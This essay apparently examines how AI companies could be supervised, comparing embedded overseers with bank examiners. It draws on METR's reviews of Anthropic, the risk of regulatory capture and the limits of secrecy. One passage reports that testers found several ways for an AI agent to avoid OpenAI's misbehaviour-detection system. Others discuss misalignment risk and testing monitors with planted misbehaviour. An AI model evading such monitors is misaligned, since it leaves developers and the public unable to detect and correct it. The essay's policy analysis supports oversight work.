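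Illinois will go further by requiring large developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. This is the first such state requirement, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). It is closer to a bank examination because an outsider looks at the company even when nothing has visibly gone wrong.

### METR's access to Anthropic

METR has some of the deepest access. It is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models and studies how they might escape human control. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access." Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Kanehiro Akinai (2026), a Japanese news editor, reports that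 they can use internal tools almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk team.

Anthropic said it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information would help malicious users and some is commercially valuable. It therefore lets outsiders read the material and publish their conclusions. Banks' defenders fear that publicity would start runs or make bankers less candid, while Anthropic worries more that rivals and criminals would use the information.

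Akinai reports that the company can require METR to remove certain sensitive details but cannot veto publication of the risk analysis. Anthropic did not pay METR for its November assessment but let METR use its models for free for the work, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August, according to its *Updates*.

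The same page gives an example of the security risk that Wills describes. Earlier in 2026, attackers stole a key that gave METR access to public AI models, and later searched METR's publicly accessible systems for weaknesses. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of whether AI agents inside these companies might operate beyond human control. In October, METR published the results of a three-week test of the system OpenAI uses to detect misbehavior by its internal agents. One tester came from METR and the other from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization. They found several ways for an agent to avoid detection, and they found that the system did not cover one major type of training when the test began. The same month, OpenAI wrote in *How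 we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) that it now monitors all such training of its most capable models.

An AI company that dislikes METR's conclusions can decline the next review, whereas a bank cannot turn its examiners away. METR has still criticized Anthropic openly. In May it wrote that an earlier Anthropic risk report, the company's own assessment of the dangers its models pose, did not adequately support its conclusion. METR objected in particular that a survey about how people used the models had too few respondents and that its questions were not specific enough.

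### The October review of misalignment

Anthropic argued in its August 2026 risk report that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of goals their developers did not intend. METR assessed that argument in Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on October 20. The three reviewers read only Anthropic's internal version of the report, because they had started before the company offered employee-like access.

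The terms allowed Anthropic to block the review or remove any part of it, which is more control than it has under the new arrangement. Anthropic removed nothing. METR made minor changes after hearing the company's comments but kept its conclusions.

Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would have revealed a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also persuaded them that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, but readers did not learn what those examples were.

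### The November assessment of AI research

METR next investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29 and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's list of what it saw, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), included measures of how training was going, the computing power used for each kind of training, test scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. But Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or to the unreleased models themselves.

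In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

Anthropic had the right to redact any information that was not already public. It let METR publish its broadest conclusions freely but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted the report and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

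The main remaining public evidence is an index that combines many tests of AI ability. On this index, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other companies' models, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less specialized in passing tests than its competitors' models.

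Someone who saw only these figures could reasonably think the acceleration was modest. METR's case for a doubling also draws on evidence the public cannot check, and METR acknowledged that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another expert with the same access might have reached a different conclusion.

Anyone can read a bank's balance sheet, but the examiners' opinion of the bank is secret. When METR evaluated Anthropic, by contrast, METR published its opinion and Anthropic withheld much of the data. A banking agency decides who may see confidential supervisory information, whereas Anthropic decided what METR had to leave out.

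METR used its access to compare what Anthropic told the public with what it had written privately. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two." The public statement was accurate if the estimate was right, but it hid how close the estimate was to two.

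That line mattered because Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI-accelerated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the assessment, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July had been low, but said the company might plausibly have crossed its early-warning threshold by then. Five days later, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress. It attributed this to its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not to what it had observed in current ones. The timing does not prove that METR's review prompted the announcement.

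Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation and accepted that this required some redaction. But he wanted Congress to see the full report and endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal to subpoena the company.

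## Whether supervisors inside AI companies would be captured

Supporters of AI supervision expect some capture but think supervision is worth the risk. Wills acknowledges the danger of deference but thinks no drawback is serious enough to defeat the case for supervision. He thinks the result depends on how well the government designs the system and whom it hires. Bennett, whose essay on the website LessWrong proposes a permanent team for each company, thinks most problems with supervision are at least as bad in other kinds of regulation. The exception he makes is capture, which he thinks supervision makes worse because supervisors have so much discretion and use it in private.

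The argument that banking's experience would repeat itself has five premises:

- supervisors depend on the firm for information;
- they use their discretion in private;
- the firm can offer them far better pay;
- daily contact with its staff shapes their outlook; and
- outsiders cannot see when they are lenient.

The evidence that the prospect of industry jobs makes bank examiners lenient is weak, and the effect of daily contact with bank staff is largely untested. Supervisors inside AI companies might be more or less susceptible to each influence than bank examiners are.

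### Information and expertise

An AI supervisor would probably depend on the company for information even more than a bank examiner does. Banks publish their balance sheets, but Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that regulators cannot reliably discover on their own which AI systems a company uses internally, what those systems can do or how employees use them. Customers and researchers soon find some of the faults in a model that a company sells, but they have no access to one that only employees use.

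The laws that California and New York passed in 2025 cover AI developers' internal use of their models. Developers must send officials confidential summaries of the risks, but not the test data behind them. Kwon and Casper found no provision in either law for independent verification. Officials have to ask for anything more, but they need inside information to know what to ask for.

A supervisor with access to the company's records would avoid only part of this problem. Bennett notes that even a large team cannot read everything and so relies on material the company has selected, and that employees can always discuss a sensitive matter in person. Supervisors could depend less on the company's selection by taking raw data, such as logs of what the models did, or an automatic feed from the company's monitoring system, but they would still need the skill to interpret it.

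The federal government has few people with that skill. Its main civilian testing center, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). If a good AI engineer costs $1 million a year, as Thomas estimates, that budget would pay for ten. Supervisors who cannot follow a company's reasoning may defer to the company even if it has no other influence over them.

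### Standards that the industry helps to set

Companies can also influence a supervisor before she arrives, by shaping what she will look for. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 interviews with AI policy experts, conducted in early 2024. The experts, most of them American, included congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks, but nobody who worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed them a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

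| Channel of influence | Interviews that named it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 | Promoting a company's own safety policy as the model for regulation |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners with officials |
| Influence over academics | 10 | Funding laboratories that need the companies' computing power |
| Managing information | 9 | Withholding facts about models while publicizing good uses |
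| Status | 7 | Officials' respect for technical experts and famous executives |

Agenda-setting matters a great deal in AI supervision because there is no agreed way to measure how dangerous a model is. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that models soon get nearly perfect scores on the standard tests, testers often fail to report how uncertain their results are, and a result may not hold once the company changes the model. A supervisor may therefore have to start with the companies' own tests and thresholds, and even if she applies them strictly, she could miss dangers they leave out.

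A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies prefer to argue about technical details, and compared this to debating the military about its own statistics. An examiner who disputes a bank's interest-rate model has the same difficulty, but she can still rely on capital rules that the bank did not write.

Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. They worried more about weak rules, or none, than about strict rules that protect large companies from competitors. But no American, British or EU authority was yet enforcing rules on general-purpose AI, so the experts could not describe how a supervisor behaves after a year inside a company.

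In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) found 249 cases in 100 news articles that fit known patterns of corporate influence. One of the most common patterns was the claim that regulation stifles innovation. The articles covered negotiations over the EU's AI law and three international summits, where one would expect heavy lobbying. The count shows that companies try to influence policy in many ways, but it doesn't measure how often they change a decision.

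### Pay and future jobs

Wills suggests that governments could attract experts by offering them public service and real authority instead of high salaries. That may help with hiring, but it does not remove the temptation of a much better-paid job later.

The studies of banking are somewhat reassuring, because regulators who moved to industry tended to have been strict. AI companies may also prefer to hire people who are good at finding flaws. But AI supervisors would have fewer possible employers. A bank examiner who offends one bank can apply to many others, while Bennett counts only three to six American companies at the frontier of AI. If there are four, a supervisor who offends one loses a quarter of the employers for whom her experience is most valuable.

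The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed disagreed about how much job moves between government and industry mattered in AI. Several expected the problem to grow once there were rules to enforce. One compared AI to nuclear energy in the 1950s, because most credible experts either worked in the industry or would want to after leaving government.

Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that AI companies already hire from American intelligence agencies. They have a legitimate reason, since foreign spies are trying to steal from them. But one of these agencies now reviews unreleased models, so some of its staff may be judging the work of a future employer.

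### Contact with company staff

Kwak thought financial regulators had identified with the industry they regulated. None of the experts in Wei and colleagues' study suggested that regulators identified with the AI industry, but this is weak evidence about embedded supervisors, because AI companies had none.

Private evaluators may already share the outlook of some company employees when they arrive. Leicht, a writer on AI policy who wants the government to back private evaluators, expects that employees would stop talking in an internal chat channel if government agents joined it. But he admits that evaluators who know their hosts well are less likely to confront them.

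However, evaluators who share the safety team's outlook may not share the chief executive's. Some chose their work because they fear that AI will cause a catastrophe. They might treat ambiguous evidence as alarming, or want to delay a model whatever the tests show. METR's reviews do not show a simple bias of this kind, since METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Anthropic's models was low, while criticizing the company's argument. Fear of a catastrophe could also make evaluators lenient, because an evaluator who thinks one company is more careful than its competitors may not want to damage it. She could go easy on that company without feeling that she had compromised.

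Other groups may also push supervisors to be stricter. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that a central AI regulator would face pressure from professions and industries that AI threatens, including education, health care, law and the media. A supervisor who delayed a safe model to please them would be serving a private interest other than the AI company's.

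Wills's safeguards include hiring people with different views and appointing a devil's advocate. On an AI team, the devil's advocate would need to argue against both trusting the company too much and overestimating the danger of AI. If everyone on the team fears AI, a colleague who doubts the danger may be as useful as one who distrusts the company.

### Access that a company can withdraw

AI companies grant access at their own discretion, the Council on Foreign Relations observes, under nondisclosure agreements and for one release at a time.

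Suppose that a harsh report raises the chance of a company refusing all further reviews from 5% to 35%, and that a reviewer could otherwise expect to carry out three more. The harsh report then costs her

(0.35 − 0.05) × 3 = 0.9 of a future review.

Even a supervisor who cares only about safety may decide that staying inside the company is worth softening one criticism. If this became a habit, it would still be capture, because it would result from the company's power to exclude her.

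The company also has something to lose, since outsiders may notice if a well-known evaluator stops publishing reviews of it. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have been preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). A public quarrel with an evaluator could worry investors, but a damning report could worry them too.

Leicht considers capture a much bigger problem while companies can choose whether to admit evaluators. He expects evaluators to become more willing to confront companies once the government requires access. But requiring access does little to make evaluators independent if each company can still choose its own. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would make the largest developers hire licensed private auditors. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire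 Their Own Referees* objects that under this and similar plans, developers would typically select and pay the organizations that certify them. An auditor that wants repeat business then has a reason to be lenient, as credit-rating agencies did before 2008, when bond issuers paid for their own ratings.

### A government with its own aims

Government supervisors don't have to worry about losing a client, but their superiors may want rapid progress in AI or want to use the models themselves. CAISI has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the center's officials to report to it informally. Critics fear that findings will be changed or toned down to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the center more money and influence. If the White House softened a finding to keep American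 companies ahead of China, that would be leniency but not necessarily capture, because the companies might have had no part in it.

The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, has a larger role in overseeing AI models than the public knew. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the agency examines unreleased models closely and sometimes slows them down. The administration has rejected or pulled back several models. VandeHei compares this to "a secret regulatory regime" and does not know why the government keeps it secret.

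Officials have been strict in these cases despite the secrecy, but outsiders cannot tell whether the models they rejected were dangerous or whether they approved more dangerous ones. A developer whose model was rejected would also struggle to show that officials had treated a competitor more leniently.

### Whether the reasons for secrecy carry over

Bankers defend secrecy mainly by arguing that publicity would start runs and make them less candid. An AI company has no depositors who can all withdraw their money in a day. Investors who sell their shares lower the price but do not take money out of the company. Bad news could still hurt a company that needs to raise money, but probably over months, giving it time to respond.

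The candor argument applies more easily to AI companies, since a company about to list its shares could lose a great deal if bad news were published. AI companies do announce some alarming findings. In September 2026 OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and that only trusted testers would initially get its strongest capabilities in that area. But customers also learn from such an announcement that the model is powerful. A company has less reason to volunteer that its monitoring has failed or that its managers ignored a warning, and a supervisor needs to know about those failures too.

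AI companies also have a reason for secrecy that rarely arises in banking, because some of their findings, such as a method for breaking encryption, would help people do harm. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (Anthropic 2026), dated December 5, describes such a case. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies wrote that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new standards designed to resist quantum computers. They had reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

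Anthropic had been much more open in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a new digital signature scheme, and on a deliberately weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected systems in use. The two decisions are consistent with a sensible rule of publishing an attack if nobody yet relies on what it breaks, and otherwise giving people time to protect themselves.

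There is a plain reason to withhold the methods, but whether to withhold the dates is harder to decide, because they would show how long the companies and the government waited before warning the public. VandeHei reports that private discussions began in the summer, but the government did not make its public announcement until December 2. But the dates might also help an adversary estimate how capable a model must be to find the weaknesses. That risk should shrink as other models improve and computer systems move to the new standards. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. The methods may have to stay secret longer, because someone could use them to read encrypted messages copied years earlier.

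The NSA had a possible conflict of interest, because a codebreaking agency might want to exploit a weakness instead of warning people about it. But VandeHei reports that it gave its warning sooner than the companies expected. The NSA also feared that China might steal the work, and the administration asked the companies to pause it, though it is unclear whether all of them did. In a joint statement, the companies argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Outsiders cannot judge this dispute without knowing how difficult the discoveries were.

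The episode also produced the nearest thing so far to a bank run. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that a week of conflicting warnings about encryption "rattled markets," so news of a dangerous capability can cause alarm well beyond one company. But the warnings were also partial, and a single clear account might have caused less alarm.

### Which bank safeguards would transfer

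Recording disagreement should transfer most easily, because it needs neither many companies nor an agreed measure of risk. A team could keep its first drafts, note every change it made after hearing from the company, and let any member send a dissent to someone outside her chain of command.

Rotation is more difficult. Wills recommends moving supervisors at least every five years, but an AI company may replace its models many times in that period. Shorter assignments would waste less technical knowledge than they would in banking, because much of what supervisors learn about AI soon goes out of date. But there are so few AI companies that nearly every move would take a supervisor who knows one company's secrets to a direct competitor. Leicht expects rotation to leave evaluators with blind spots, so he thinks the government will have to oversee the evaluators too.

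Wills also recommends a waiting period of several years before a supervisor may join a company she has supervised. Even a one-year wait might work better in AI than in banking, because her knowledge of the company's plans would lose much of its value before she could join. But the wait could also discourage more people from becoming supervisors, if they feared their skills would become outdated just as quickly.

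Horizontal examinations could partly make up for the lack of agreed measures. Suppose supervisors secretly plant examples of misbehavior in the logs of four companies. If three companies' monitoring systems catch 90% of the examples and the fourth company's catches 60%, the supervisors can ask that company why without first deciding what percentage is safe. The comparison would not reveal a weakness that all four share. The supervisors would also have to explain the better methods to the fourth company without giving away its competitors' secrets.

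*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* favors several private overseers over one central regulator. Several overseers would be harder to influence than one, but if companies can choose among them, the overseers may compete by being lenient, as some scholars think banking agencies did. The government could instead assign each company an overseer. AI Frontiers favors requiring developers to buy liability insurance, so that the insurers who judge the risk stand to lose their own money. But an insurer cannot lose more than it has, so it may pay too little attention to the largest disasters.

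Even assigned overseers might make the same mistakes, because a new evaluator would probably recruit from the same small community as METR. A second overseer with a different background, such as computer security, might catch more problems than another evaluator like METR would.

The Council on Foreign Relations suggests putting funding and access into one multiyear agreement that covers unreleased models. A company then could not quietly withdraw either one after a bad report. This would protect a private evaluator from the threat of exclusion better than rotation or a waiting period.

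Congress requires banking agencies to act when a bank's capital falls below set levels. AI has no similar threshold, but supervisors could be required to act after a set time instead. Any serious concern that a company had not resolved within 60 days, for instance, could go automatically to a senior official, who would have to act or explain in writing why not. The Council on Foreign Relations proposes continuous monitoring, along with certifying companies' processes, because tests of a particular model soon go out of date. But Silicon Valley Bank's examiners wrote many findings about procedures while the bank's exposure grew. AI supervisors would therefore have to keep testing what the models can do as well as how the company manages them.

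### What supervisors could publish about themselves

The Council on Foreign Relations proposes three levels of disclosure: public ratings, findings shared only with the company, and classified details of dangerous capabilities. It wants officials to set the boundaries between them before the first classified finding, because national security secrecy tends to expand when nobody has defined its limits. All three levels concern the company and its models, but supervisors could also keep a separate public record of their own conduct.

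| What they could publish | What it might reveal | What they would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays them, who can end their access and who can remove text from their reports | Whether the company has power over them | Very little |
| How many requests for records the company refused or answered late | Whether they depend on what the company chooses to show | The subject of each request |
| How long the company took to fix each serious concern | Whether they tolerate delay | Technical details of the problem |
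| How many findings their superiors dropped or softened | Deference to the company or fear within the agency | The findings themselves |
| Where departing supervisors go next | Possible favors to future employers | Names of junior staff |

METR already does a little of this by disclosing when a company has redacted a METR report and whether the report's conclusions depend on the missing material.

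Suppose a supervisory team reports that it raised 24 serious concerns at one company in a year, that five were still open after six months, and that the team's superiors softened six, four of them after meeting the company's executives. Those figures would give readers good reason to ask about the four concerns without revealing how to misuse the company's models. The executives may simply have corrected factual mistakes. An auditor with a security clearance could read the files on those four and a random sample of the others, then publish how many of the changes the evidence supported.

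Such figures could tempt supervisors to raise trivial concerns to look busy, or to mention serious ones only in conversation. The auditor could check for trivial concerns by grading them, and could partly check for unrecorded ones by asking company staff what the supervisors had told them. The figures would also identify the company, because there are too few AI companies to hide one in an average, and investors might react to the five open concerns. Waiting a year to publish would reduce that problem, because the company would probably have replaced the models concerned by then. Most of the supervisors would still be in their jobs and able to answer for their decisions.
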